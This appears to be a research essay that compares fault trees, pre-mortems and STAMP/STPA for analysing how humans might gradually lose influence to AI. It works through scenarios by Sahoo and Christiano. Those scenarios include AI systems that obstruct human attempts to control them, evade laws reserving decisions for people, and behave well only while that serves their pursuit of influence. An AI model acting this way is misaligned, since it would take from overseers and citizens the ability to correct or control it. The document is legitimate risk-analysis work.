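Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that the probabilities people give to two complementary descriptions can add up to more or less than 100 per cent, whereas support theory implies that they add up to exactly 100. For example, somebody could say that people have a 25 per cent chance of losing their influence and, when asked separately, a 60 per cent chance of keeping it. Analysts can at least detect this inconsistency by asking both questions, which takes almost no effort.

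### Announcing that the project has failed

A pre-mortem has no diagram. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it for project teams, and Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, sets out the usual procedure:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep quiet about because they seem impolitic.
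4. Everyone reads out one reason in turn, starting with the project manager, and they continue until the group has recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing algorithms for military planners. A member who had said nothing in a long opening meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. It turned out that the developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another session, an executive attributed the imagined failure of a billion-dollar environmental project to interest waning when the chief executive retired.

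In the laptop case, one person in the room knew about the problem and another knew the solution, and the pre-mortem gave them an excuse to speak. Klein's stories are much better evidence that pre-mortems get people to share what they know than that they help people discover causes nobody has thought of.

### What the 30 per cent was

Klein cites one piece of research, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event has already occurred increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 per cent. The result was more modest, according to *The premortem*, a chapter that reviews the evidence for the technique. People produced about 30 per cent more reasons when they treated the event as certain than when they considered that it might happen. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington didn't assess whether the reasons were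 good.

Someone who lists 13 reasons why a car won't start instead of 10 may have remembered the ignition, or may have added three more kinds of vandalism. The stronger claim has spread anyway. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, recommended pre-mortems to its members in 2017. Its *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* attaches Klein's article and says studies have shown an increase of up to 30 per cent in the ability to identify risks.

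In a later experiment described in *The premortem*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu under five conditions. Imagining that the plan had already failed reduced students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The students who listed only cons were also looking for weaknesses, so the extra fall probably came from treating failure as certain. After the students suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

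A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a university's plan for handling a possible security breach, in which everyone had five days to change their email password. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than students who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, people working alone and in groups lost about the same amount of confidence, although a sample that small could easily miss a real difference.

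Reducing confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. These ratings can't show whether they were, because a method that made people doubt good and bad plans equally would produce the same results.

### A torpedo, an obstacle and a football league

The most informative test of quality, in Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, compared the pre-mortem with ordinary brainstorming on a real engineering case. According to *The premortem*, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team learned one of the two methods, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics, who didn't know which method each team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. Risks that scored above 70 on both counted as quality risks.

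The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to identify the risks that people had missed in the historical case behind the scenario, so the experiment checks their lists against real events. But the effective sample is smaller than the 101 participants, because they worked in teams of four to six, which makes 17 to 25 teams, and members of a team influence one another. Brainstorming is also a weak comparison, because it gives people neither the assumption of failure nor a structure to search.

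An experiment with 52 army cadets provides some evidence about behaviour. Working in teams, they completed six timed field exercises, three after a pre-mortem and three after evaluating their plan the standard military way. After a pre-mortem, teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or to finish. Two follow-up experiments compared the pre-mortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. In one, 72 people produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions with either method, but the reasons fell into different categories. In the other, 82 people assessed a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons. Because the two methods produced different kinds of reasons, an analyst with time for both should probably use both.

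The largest set of experiments produced the least encouraging results. In *Problems with Premortems*, Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer report three studies and a pilot with a total of 2,345 people. Participants predicted basketball play-offs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Before the task, some imagined a bad outcome and explained it. Others imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome without being told which kind, or were not asked to imagine anything.

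The pre-mortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failure were more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were also no more likely than the others to use opportunities to improve their results, for example by doing research or revising a prediction.

These participants worked alone, without a project or colleagues, so they weren't following Klein's procedure. Blaming luck is also fairly sensible when the outcome is a basketball game they aren't playing in, though less so for a health goal. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, through a year-long project. Those teams mostly named causes within their own control, such as poor communication and a game with too many levels. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons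 for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent it. Surprisingly few teams made their games simpler, although they had named complexity as one of the main dangers.

So people can blame themselves, write down the remedy and still not apply it. A pre-mortem on disempowerment would be especially prone to both problems. A company might blame its competitors for its imagined part in the outcome, and a government might blame other governments. By Kulveit and colleagues' argument, each would probably be partly right, so the excuse would be very hard to challenge.

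### The nearest thing to a contest

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which one group uses a fault tree and another uses a pre-mortem on the same problem. EFCOG's records from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear site in South Carolina, are the closest substitute. Project teams there ran 39 pre-mortems over almost eight years and identified 1,232 risks. A typical session took about three hours and produced 32 risks, with a range of 11 to 60.

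The teams later broke each project down into its elements, such as design, permits, construction and testing, and reviewed them one at a time. This is a form of decomposition, though not a fault tree, since it has no gates. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 313 (74 per cent) came from the pre-mortems and the rest from the element-by-element reviews.

The pre-mortem got 74 per cent of the credit for the risks found, but this could be because it always came first. It therefore got the credit for every risk that both methods would have found. Suppose that two equally good methods each find 65 per cent of all risks, independently of each other. Out of 100 risks, the first finds 65, and the second adds 65 per cent of the remaining 35, or about 23. The first method then also gets 74 per cent of the credit.

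The proportions of high, moderate and low risks were similar for both methods, so the later reviews did not just add minor risks. EFCOG suggests that the reviews found additional risks either because the teams knew more by then or because they worked from guide lists and breakdowns of possible risks. The second explanation would modestly favour trees, because it would mean that a prepared structure reminded people of risks they had missed when they started with a blank sheet. But the pruned-tree experiments suggest that people would also have trusted that structure too much where it had gaps.

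A long list of risks may include many that don't matter, though EFCOG presents the number a session produces as a strength of the method. Nineteen projects had graded their risks by the time of the analysis. If the registers belong to those 19 and each pre-mortem produced the usual 34 or so risks, the teams started with about 650 and kept fewer than half. The others may have been duplicates or too minor to record.

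### From a stalled car to a society

The errors people make with pruned trees probably carry over to disempowerment, because they arise from what people can bring to mind and not from anything specific to cars. They may well be worse there, because people trying to foresee the loss of human influence over decades get almost no feedback on their judgments. Mechanics soon find out whether a diagnosis was right, and those tested still made only about half the adjustment they should have.

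The results on pre-mortems are harder to apply to gradual disempowerment, because the method assumes a team, a plan and a manager who can change the plan, and a society has none of these. A ministry does, and its staff may know things that nobody says in meetings, such as that officials have stopped reading the AI system's recommendations before approving them. This closely resembles the laptop problem, so a pre-mortem on how one institution lost control of its own decisions seems reasonable. It is much less clear what a pre-mortem could reveal about how the economy, the state and culture would interact in 30 years, because the participants have no unspoken knowledge of that to share.

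Pre-mortems have been used on national strategy. Miller took part in a couple of dozen reviews of American military concepts and strategies between 2002 and 2007, and says the reviewers always learned something new from a pre-mortem. This is a practitioner's recollection, with no comparison group. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) also warn that news of a pre-mortem may leak and undermine support for the strategy, and that participants may use the exercise to weaken or delay the plan in a futile attempt to remove all risk. They have therefore run their sessions quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. Such secrecy would be awkward when the question is whether the public is losing its influence, though it may suit a defence ministry. Without a record, nobody could later check which of the imagined failures had come true.

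Most of the participants in these experiments were students and online volunteers, but experiments on other kinds of training suggest that officials have similar biases and that some of these are easy to reduce. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, worked with most of the national risk analysts in one European country and found that training made them less prone to favour evidence for what they already believed. A government could give such training to the people who draw its trees or run its pre-mortems, but the training wouldn't supply branches missing from a tree, and researchers can measure overconfidence only on questions that have answers.

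Both methods could also make disempowerment seem more likely than the evidence warrants. A pre-mortem starts from the premise that it has happened, and a tree describes failure in far more detail than success. If participants leave more worried, the exercise itself may be the cause. A cautious organiser would record their estimates beforehand and ask a second group to explain, in equal detail, how people had kept their influence. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer's comparison with imagined success shows why the second group is worth including.

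A direct test of the two methods would be fairly cheap. Researchers could follow Gallop's example and take a historical case in which a group slowly lost its influence, such as the English landed aristocracy, and disguise the names and dates. Some teams would draw a fault tree, some would do a pre-mortem, and some would do both, half of them in each order. Historians who didn't know which method a team had used would then compare the causes the team listed with the ones they believe mattered. The historians would disagree about some causes, and a disguised aristocracy is an imperfect stand-in for humanity. But the test would measure how many real causes of a slow decline teams find with each method, which none of the experiments with cars, torpedoes or passwords did.

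## Which method better exposes necessary conditions, common causes and intervention points?

Without a direct experiment, an analyst can still try both methods on one case. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, by Subramanyam Sahoo, describes government "circa 2049", when AI systems can do most of the intellectual work that people do, and explains how people lost their influence over it. It is a research paper rather than the product of a workshop, but like a pre-mortem, it starts from a failure and describes how it came about. Turning this account into a fault tree shows that the tree is better at identifying events that were not necessary for the outcome, while the story better explains who acts, when and why.

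### A story from 2049, taken apart

Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting slower, larger problems. In order, the main events are:

1. AI systems choose which information reaches officials and the public, and they favour whatever attracts attention.
2. Institutions move money and staff to visible crises and away from prevention.
3. Experts on long-term problems leave, or their employers move them to emergency work.
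4. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive beside the AI systems, so institutions bypass it more and more often.
5. Officials lose the skill and standing to challenge what the AI systems recommend.
6. Rebuilding that capacity would cost more than any institution is willing to pay.
7. The values built into AI systems in the 2020s stay in force while people's own values change.

Sahoo calls this a "single causal chain", but its links must depend on other conditions that the story takes for granted. If it were literally a single chain, each event would be enough to cause the next, so every gate in the fault tree would have one input and the only basic event would be the first. The minimal cut set would be {AI systems favour whatever attracts attention}, which would be enough to disempower people permanently. But newspapers favoured whatever attracted attention long before AI, and governments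 still employed long-term planners.

An author's proposed remedies can help identify those conditions. Sahoo wants constitutional protection for prevention budgets, which suggests that event 2 happens only if those budgets are unprotected. He also wants to require human deliberation on some important decisions, so event 4 presumably happens only where no rule requires it.

The analyst also has to ask what else could have caused each event. Sahoo mentions the cost of human judgement, but mainly as something that looks excessive in a politics driven by outrage. Officials might turn to AI in calmer times too, because it is cheaper or because rival governments are using it. With that alternative added, the basic events are:

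- V: AI systems favour whatever attracts attention
- B: budgets follow attention
- L: no law reserves major decisions for people
- P: officials lose practice because AI systems or contractors do the work
- N: nobody pays to rebuild the lost capacity
- C: AI is cheaper than officials, or rival governments use it

Let the top event be "officials can no longer challenge their AI systems' decisions or regain the ability to do so". It requires a government to hand over its decisions, officials to lose the ability to judge them, and nobody to rebuild that ability:

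T = L·(V + C)·(V·B + P)·N

Multiplying out and removing the redundant product leaves three minimal cut sets: {V, B, L, N}, {V, P, L, N} and {C, P, L, N}. The events in Sahoo's story, V, B, L, P and N, form a cut set but not a minimal one, because the outcome would still follow if either B or P alone were removed.

Event 7 no longer appears because this definition of the top event makes fixed values a consequence of officials being unable to challenge the systems. Fixed values therefore belong on the right-hand side of a bow-tie diagram, though they may well be the worst part of the outcome. In Sahoo's example, AI systems built in 2026 might give too little weight to the far future or to the welfare of digital minds, and people who recognised the mistake by 2050 would be unable to correct it.

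### What the translation loses and gains

The tree leaves out the order of events and the way they reinforce one another. In Sahoo's account, officials who have lost capacity delegate more, and delegating more further reduces their capacity. The tree treats P as a basic event, so it doesn't show what led to it.

The tree also leaves out the reasons for each step. "Budgets follow attention" sounds like negligence, but a manager who moves an analyst from flood forecasting to flood relief during a flood is probably doing the right thing. Sahoo's argument depends on such choices being reasonable, because he thinks institutions lose human influence by responding rationally to their circumstances. He adds that an AI system pursuing a stated objective can look more legitimate than an official using personal judgement, especially when a decision is too complex for people to check. A reformer who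 had only the tree might try to make officials more careful, which would do little if they were already careful.

The tree does make omissions easier to see. Nothing appears beneath V, although somebody must decide what the AI systems promote. Sahoo criticises other proposals for treating outrage as an external shock when people can profit from provoking it, but acknowledges that his own model does the same. Nothing appears beneath N either, which leaves unexplained why no political party would campaign to rebuild the civil service. Jedlička finds this kind of gap in gradual scenarios generally, and it is easier to overlook in a story that moves quickly to its ending.

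### The same ending by another route

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tells a story with a very similar ending. He begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. It is easier to find out by trial and error how to persuade somebody to vote for a candidate than how to help that person decide well. AI widens the gap because it can try a vast number of strategies for anything measurable. In his story, police forces end up reducing complaints instead of crime, and investors are surrounded by advisers who convince them that their money is having an effect.

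For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually this work becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people automate it too. AI systems pursuing simple goals then resist large-scale attempts to fix the problems. There may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

In both stories, AI systems pursue a measurable substitute for what people want, people keep their formal positions after losing the power that went with them, and there is no obvious moment of failure. But the stories are alike mostly at the beginning and the end. In between, Sahoo's officials become less capable, while Christiano's people could keep all their abilities and still fall behind because the world has become too complicated for them. Training officials would therefore help much more in Sahoo's story than in Christiano's.

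Christiano's story therefore adds two basic events to the tree: W, "decisions become too complex even for skilled people", and O, "AI systems obstruct human attempts to control them". W is another way for officials to lose the ability to judge. O could defeat both a law that reserves decisions for people and an attempt to rebuild their capacity:

T = (L + O)·(V + C)·(V·B + P + W)·(N + O)

The tree now has ten minimal cut sets instead of three. One of them, {C, W, O}, is close to the shortest version of Christiano's story. It shares no events with {V, B, L, N}, a short version of Sahoo's story, even though the same summary would fit both endings.

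### Necessary conditions

Every event in a story can look necessary because the story contains only one sequence of events. To test whether an event is a necessary condition, the analyst removes it and looks for another way to reach the next event.

V, the first step in Sahoo's chain, fails this test on his own evidence. To set the rates in his model, Sahoo cites estimates that Britain's prison service lost about 8 per cent of its internal capability a year when private contractors took over operations, and that the US Department of Defense lost 10 to 12 per cent of its technical capability a year as it contracted out more work. Neither loss required an AI system to choose the news.

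His study of the American federal budget points the same way. Spending that he classifies as prevention fell from 150 billion dollars in 2007 to 92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, and never recovered from the diversion of money during the financial crisis. Sahoo presents this as evidence that crises drain institutions. But nearly all of the decline came before AI had much of a role in government, so it is also evidence that V is unnecessary. (His statement that prevention fell from 86 to 52 per cent of total federal spending can't be right, because the whole budget was about 2.7 trillion dollars in 2007. The percentages presumably refer to prevention and crisis spending combined.)

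A tree makes this test much quicker. In the version drawn from Sahoo's story with C added, L and N are in all three minimal cut sets, so both are necessary. N is there by definition, since the top event includes failure to regain the lost ability. L seems to be a real finding, and from this tree alone a government might conclude that it needed only a law reserving major decisions for people. Neither event is necessary once O is added, because AI systems could evade the law and could obstruct the rebuilding even if somebody paid for it. No event appears in all ten cut sets of the larger tree.

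So a tree immediately shows which events are necessary, but only among the routes that somebody has included. The experiments with pruned trees suggest that people seldom notice the missing routes. A vivid story can make them even harder to notice. In the first comment on Christiano's *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai doubted that a single scenario could cover most of the risk from AI, and listed five others, including a country that lets a single AI control its whole economy to gain an advantage over its rivals. Christiano replied that he was describing what happens if people fail to make AI systems try to do what their operators want, not everything that could go wrong with AI. Dai then warned that readers might remember the vivid story and come to think of it as the main or only danger.

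Whether an event looks necessary also depends on how broadly the analyst describes it. If the analyst broadened V to "AI systems pursue a measurable substitute for what people want", it would cover much more of both stories and might appear in every cut set. But a broader event is less useful for deciding what to prevent.

### Common causes

V occurs twice in the formula, as a reason to delegate and as part of the loss of expertise. O also occurs twice. The algebra accounts for these common causes automatically.

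It misses the influence of competition, which the tree mentions only under C. Competition could also discourage a government from passing a law that slowed its decisions (L) or from paying to rebuild its civil service while its rivals spent the money on AI (N). If competition were enough to cause C, L and N, the cut set {C, P, L, N} would shrink to competition and P. An analyst might notice this by looking for motives in the stories, since Christiano expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives a similar reason why organisations would keep using AI to pursue short-term goals, even if all of them would do better by stopping together.

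The recurrence of a motive across stories is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the stories are not independent. Sahoo cites Christiano, Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh, and Clarke was explicitly filling in Christiano's story. These writers may all mention competition because it is important, or because they have read the same few texts.

Safeguards can share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether AI safety techniques have independent *failure modes*, meaning the conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. This matters because many researchers rely on defence in depth, in which several imperfect techniques back one another up.

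Sahoo considers three safeguards: a public register of objections to AI decisions, a guaranteed minimum of attention for important issues, and a record of how each decision came about. All three depend on people who can understand the information and act on it, so losing those people would disable all three. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that prevention and recovery may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure.

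Stories can also suggest how a shared cause would work. In the second part of his post, Christiano imagines AI systems that seek influence and behave well as long as good behaviour serves that purpose. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack creates conditions very different from their training. Some systems fail, their failures make conditions stranger, and more systems fail. An analyst who reads this story would know to expect joint failure during a crisis, which a fault-tree box labelled "many AI systems fail together" would not show on its own.

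### Intervention points

The minimal path sets show how much Christiano's two events change the advice:

| Sahoo's events and C | With W and O added |
|---|---|
| {L} | {L, O} |
| {N} | {N, O} |
| {V, C} | {V, C} |
| {V, P} | {V, P, W} |
| {B, P} | {B, P, W} |

Before the addition, protecting prevention budgets and keeping officials in practice was one reliable way to prevent the top event. Now somebody would also have to keep decisions simple enough for skilled people to understand. Only {V, C} is unchanged. It is probably the least practical of the five, because preventing C would mean keeping AI more expensive than officials and persuading every rival government not to use it.

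The path sets fit Sahoo's simulations fairly well. Without reform, the simulated institutions pass the point of no return after about 18 years. Registers of objections and guaranteed attention delay this to about 25 years, and protected budgets to about 38. In the tree, a register prevents none of the basic events, and B is not a path set by itself. Because most of the tree comes from Sahoo's story, this fit shows consistency but is not independent confirmation.

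Sahoo's story gives some indication of who would have to act and when, which a path set does not. A legislature would have to protect the budgets before the experts left, preferably by a rule that only a large majority could change. Sahoo also suggests warning signs, such as prevention experts leaving their jobs sooner or people challenging AI recommendations less often. His dates are much less useful than his order of events, because different assumptions about how quickly institutions lose capacity move the point of no return from about 8 years to as many as 50.

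### Can the response wait?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson questions whether anyone needs to choose intervention points yet, because he thinks work on the problem can probably wait. A hostile AI takeover or a coup might become obvious only when it was too late to stop, with powerful AI systems or people pushing hard for it to succeed. People would have time to watch a gradual loss of influence develop and to understand it better than they can today. They could also use advanced AI to find remedies, if it wasn't severely misaligned.

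On Sahoo's account, however, objecting to AI decisions, auditing them and designing new institutions all require expertise, money and public standing, which people are losing. Remedies that depend on these may no longer work by the time they are urgently needed.

The reply relies on an assumption that his model builds in. Let C be human capacity in a given year (not the event C in the tree) and D the share of decisions delegated to AI. Next year's capacity is

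C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

With full delegation and no practice, 83 per cent of capacity remains after one year and about 16 per cent after ten. Sahoo treats it as a robust result that a point of no return appears whether decline is slow or fast. But because nothing in this equation can increase capacity, it will eventually fall below any threshold above zero as long as delegation continues, and the rates affect only when this happens.

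If training restored 5 percentage points of the original capacity each year, capacity would settle at 0.05 / 0.17, or about 29 per cent, instead of falling to zero. Whether that was enough would depend on the threshold. Davidson's AI assistance could help restore capacity if it taught officials to understand decisions, but could reduce it if it made the decisions for them.

People might also see the problem and still not act. One of Kulveit's co-authors, replying to Davidson, imagines leaders who accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. When one leader accepts, the others come under pressure to do the same. Even leaders who want to cooperate may be unable to agree on how to divide the benefits.

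Clarke's example of the Māori in New Zealand shows that a slow loss can be hard to stop. Between 1769 and 1872 they went from being the country's only inhabitants to having limited influence over its future. Trade with the British brought them guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars with tribes that had them, so each tribe had good reasons to trade, including by selling land. When the British turned against them, they faced broken agreements, confiscation and war. They had a century to respond, but by the time they resisted, the settlers were well established. The comparison is imperfect because the Māori faced other people with an army and an empire, whereas Davidson is considering AI systems that may not seek power.

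Waiting for a clear warning may also fail. Clarke suggests that if change is too fast, the first warning may be the catastrophe itself, and if change is too slow, people may ignore the warnings or never receive any. Christiano adds that people who are good at correcting small failures may never see a medium-sized failure that would alarm them.

Davidson's argument is persuasive for detailed remedies, because nobody today knows enough about the AI systems of 2049 to write rules for them, and later reformers will know more. It is much less persuasive for measures that preserve the ability to respond, such as keeping some officials in practice and funding people who can audit AI systems. Those measures are fairly cheap while the experts still have jobs, and they would help against several of the routes in the tree.

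### Using both methods

The exercise with Sahoo's and Christiano's stories suggests a procedure that combines the two methods:

1. Several groups write stories of how people lost their influence, without seeing one another's work. The groups should come from different fields and, as far as possible, should not have read the same accounts.
2. An analyst extracts the events and records who acted, when and why in a separate table, so that this information survives the translation.
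3. The analyst draws a tree, asking of each step what else had to be true and what else could have caused the same event.
4. Somebody who did not draw the tree looks for empty branches, such as a gate with only one input or an important event with nothing beneath it.
5. New groups write stories about those branches, and the analyst adds the results to the tree.

Researchers have already tried parts of this. *Threat Model Literature Review*, by members of DeepMind's safety team, collects and categorises published accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* selects passages from the literature with enough causal detail to explain how an outcome arose, a sensible rule for extracting events. Clarke's post is an example of the last step. Christiano had said little about why people would fail to correct the problem, and Clarke proposed five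 reasons: competition, lobbying by those who benefit, real doubt about whether anything is wrong, dependence on AI combined with lost skills, and opposition from the AI systems. Clarke thinks the first three would mainly delay a correction, while the last two could make the loss permanent.

Jedlička's list of neglected social processes could guide the search for empty branches. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. A public that expected to lose its influence might stop voting, or might revolt years before any AI system could replace it. Jedlička's point that countries will adopt AI at different speeds suggests a story in which one country keeps a capable civil service and helps others rebuild theirs. That story would give event N some causes and some obstacles.

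The organisers can estimate how many causes the stories have missed by using a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one set of stories contains 20 distinct causes, a second set also contains 20, and 10 appear in both, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. The two sets contain 30 of these between them, so about 10 are missing. If only four causes appeared in both sets, the estimated total would be 100, with 64 still missing. The estimate assumes that the two sets are independent and that every cause is equally easy to think of. If the people writing the stories have read the same material, the sets will overlap more and the list will look more complete than it is.

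The procedure would have failed to find the main routes to disempowerment if the estimated number of missing causes stayed high as the groups wrote more stories. It would also have failed if leaving out just one story changed which events were necessary. The tree in this section can't support a claim about necessary conditions for that reason, since adding Christiano's story removed the only two it had. A third sign of failure would be if the only necessary conditions came from the wording of the top event, such as "nobody regains control".

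Two teams should also draw trees from the same set of stories without consulting each other. They will choose different boxes and labels, which is harmless. But they might also draw different recommendations from their path sets, with one team favoring protecting budgets and the other favoring restricting what AI systems may decide. If they still disagree after matching their events, the recommendations depend on who drew the tree. A government would then have no good reason to prefer either tree to the opinions of the people who drew it.

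## Would a model of feedback and control serve better than either?

Fault trees and pre-mortems are both built around an end-state, and they give little space to what people do along the way to correct their institutions, such as voting out a government or refusing an order. With a model of feedback and control, analysts start from those corrections and check whether they still work. The best argument for using such a model instead of a fault tree comes from accidents in which every part worked as intended.

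### When nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), describes a chemical reactor in England whose computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. It did this when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the cooling water was only starting to increase, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

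More reliable parts would not have prevented this. An engineer could draw a fault tree for the accident afterwards, with an AND gate over "catalyst is present" and "an alarm holds the water at a low flow". But an analyst who asks what could break is unlikely to think of that combination beforehand. Leveson complains that many trees contain a box labelled "Software Fails", which is useless when the software has done what its designers asked. Gradual disempowerment could consist almost entirely of parts doing what they are meant to do, such as companies cutting costs and tax offices collecting money from whoever has it.

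Her other objection concerns time. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had shut down refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff. No single decision made the plant dangerous. A worker's omission during pipe washing set off the leak, but Leveson argues that something else would have otherwise. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) adds that the alarms and several other defences were all out of action that night, which looks like an extraordinary coincidence only if one ignores the preceding years.

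A fault tree for Bhopal should include cost-cutting as a common cause, but it would still show the defences as either working or broken, when the useful warning was that they were getting worse. Leveson thinks organisations under pressure to save money drift towards higher risk in a fairly predictable way. Kulveit and colleagues expect societies under competition to drift towards disempowerment in much the same way, though that drift need not end in an accident like the gas leak.

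### Controllers, actions and feedback

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. A *controller* acts on a process to keep it within limits, called *constraints*, and receives *feedback* about the result. Accidents happen when constraints are missing or nobody enforces them adequately.

Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. The controller must have a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of how the process works, and a way to find out its current state. A thermostat has a target temperature, a switch for the boiler, a very simple model (the boiler warms the room) and a thermometer. If any one of these is missing, it can't control the temperature. A fault tree would represent this as loss of control, with an OR gate over the loss of each condition.

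STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis based on this model. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes it as similar to fault tree analysis but covering a wider range of scenarios, including ones in which nothing fails. The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions, and then looks for reasons each might occur.

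### Citizens and the state, step by step

Jedlička summarizes the feared political end-state as a government run by AI that is effective but has no means of democratic participation. The loss might then be defined as "citizens can no longer change what the state does", which is compatible with good public services. Leveson uses *hazard* to mean a condition that leads to a loss when the surroundings are bad enough. Here the hazard could be "the state can run without its citizens' work, taxes or consent". Under a well-meaning government this might do no harm for decades, just as a toxic release harms nobody if nobody is nearby.

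The relationship between citizens and the state can be drawn as a loop, with citizens as the controller and the state as the process they control. Citizens act on the state by voting, paying or withholding taxes, and working for it or refusing to. They get feedback from the news, official statistics and their own dealings with public offices. Leveson's general diagram for American industries has Congress and state legislatures at the top, so the analyst has to add voters above them. The state also controls citizens through laws and police, so a fuller diagram would need a second loop running the other way.

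STPA lists unsafe actions of four kinds: those that are missing when needed, those that cause harm, those that come at the wrong time, and those that last for the wrong length of time.

| Problem | Elections | Taxes and labour |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Voters re-elect a government that ignores them | Citizens have nothing to withhold because the state gets its money and work elsewhere |
| Harmful | Voters choose a party that promises to replace judges with AI | A strike by officials persuades ministers to automate their jobs |
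| Too late | Voters demand change after the police have stopped needing people | Officials strike after their replacements are running |
| Too short | Voters lose interest before a reform reaches the ministries | Strikers return to work for a promise that the state can later break |

Few of these are failures in the ordinary sense. A strike can go ahead as planned and still speed up automation, and an analyst looking only for breakdowns in democracy would probably miss it.

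**Find the reasons.** The analyst now goes round the loop and asks how each part could decay as AI takes over from people.

Elections could lose their effect while still appearing to work. Leveson describes an American air force system with a relief valve and a backup. An operator pressed the button to open the main valve, and a light indicated that it had opened. But the light's circuit detected only that power had reached the valve, which was still shut. The operator therefore didn't open the backup, and the system exploded. A risk assessment had correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail together, but it had left out the wiring. A change of government could mislead people in the same way, because it would show that voters had chosen new leaders but not that the AI systems in the ministries had changed what they do.

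Taxes could stop making a state responsive to its citizens if most of its revenue came from elsewhere, as in a rentier state. In 2004, fees from pharmaceutical companies supplied more than half the funding of the FDA centre that approves new drugs in the United States. Leveson reports that some scientists and regulators feared the agency had come to treat these companies as its clients. A state that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies might come to treat them the same way, even if every citizen still filed a tax return.

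Feedback could weaken too, and Leveson writes that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". People who work for a state can tell their neighbours what is going on inside it, and automation removes those workers. Economic statistics may not fill the gap, since Kulveit and colleagues expect that growth could continue throughout disempowerment, and voters who judge a government by growth would see no reason to intervene.

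Finally, the loop could become too slow. If elections come every four years and a ministry can automate itself in 18 months, the change could be complete two and a half years before voters have a chance to object.

Reversing these reasons gives constraints. One might be that no ministry may give up its last human staff until an election has been held. Another might be that auditors check after each election whether the policies voters rejected have stopped, which is like measuring the position of the valve. A fault tree could include either idea, but drawing one doesn't prompt analysts to compare the speed of a change with the speed of the response. The one-way flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* leaves out the response.

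### STAMP applied to loss of control

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to apply this approach to loss of control over AI. (This is Steve Barrett, not the Barrett who worked on ASI-PATH.) In its model, human controllers supervise a system that contains an AI. The paper lists ways in which the controller, the process, the actions and the feedback could each lead to loss of control.

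Several of the scenarios need no hostile AI. In one, people know they should restrict or shut down a system but are unwilling to, because a business earns its money from it, a public service can't run without it, or powerful investors object. The off switch works and the operator knows when to use it, so a fault tree that listed only broken switches and ignorant operators would miss the problem. In another, a government relaxes a safeguard because there have been no accidents, although the safeguard itself or luck may have prevented them.

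Barrett and colleagues follow Leveson in arguing that controls weaken gradually as organisations grow complacent or people's understanding of the system goes out of date. These vulnerabilities accumulate until some event exploits several at once. Investigators should then repair the organisation that allowed the weakening, as well as preventing a repeat of the event. Before such an event, regular audits and formal reviews of proposed changes can pick up weak signals of trouble.

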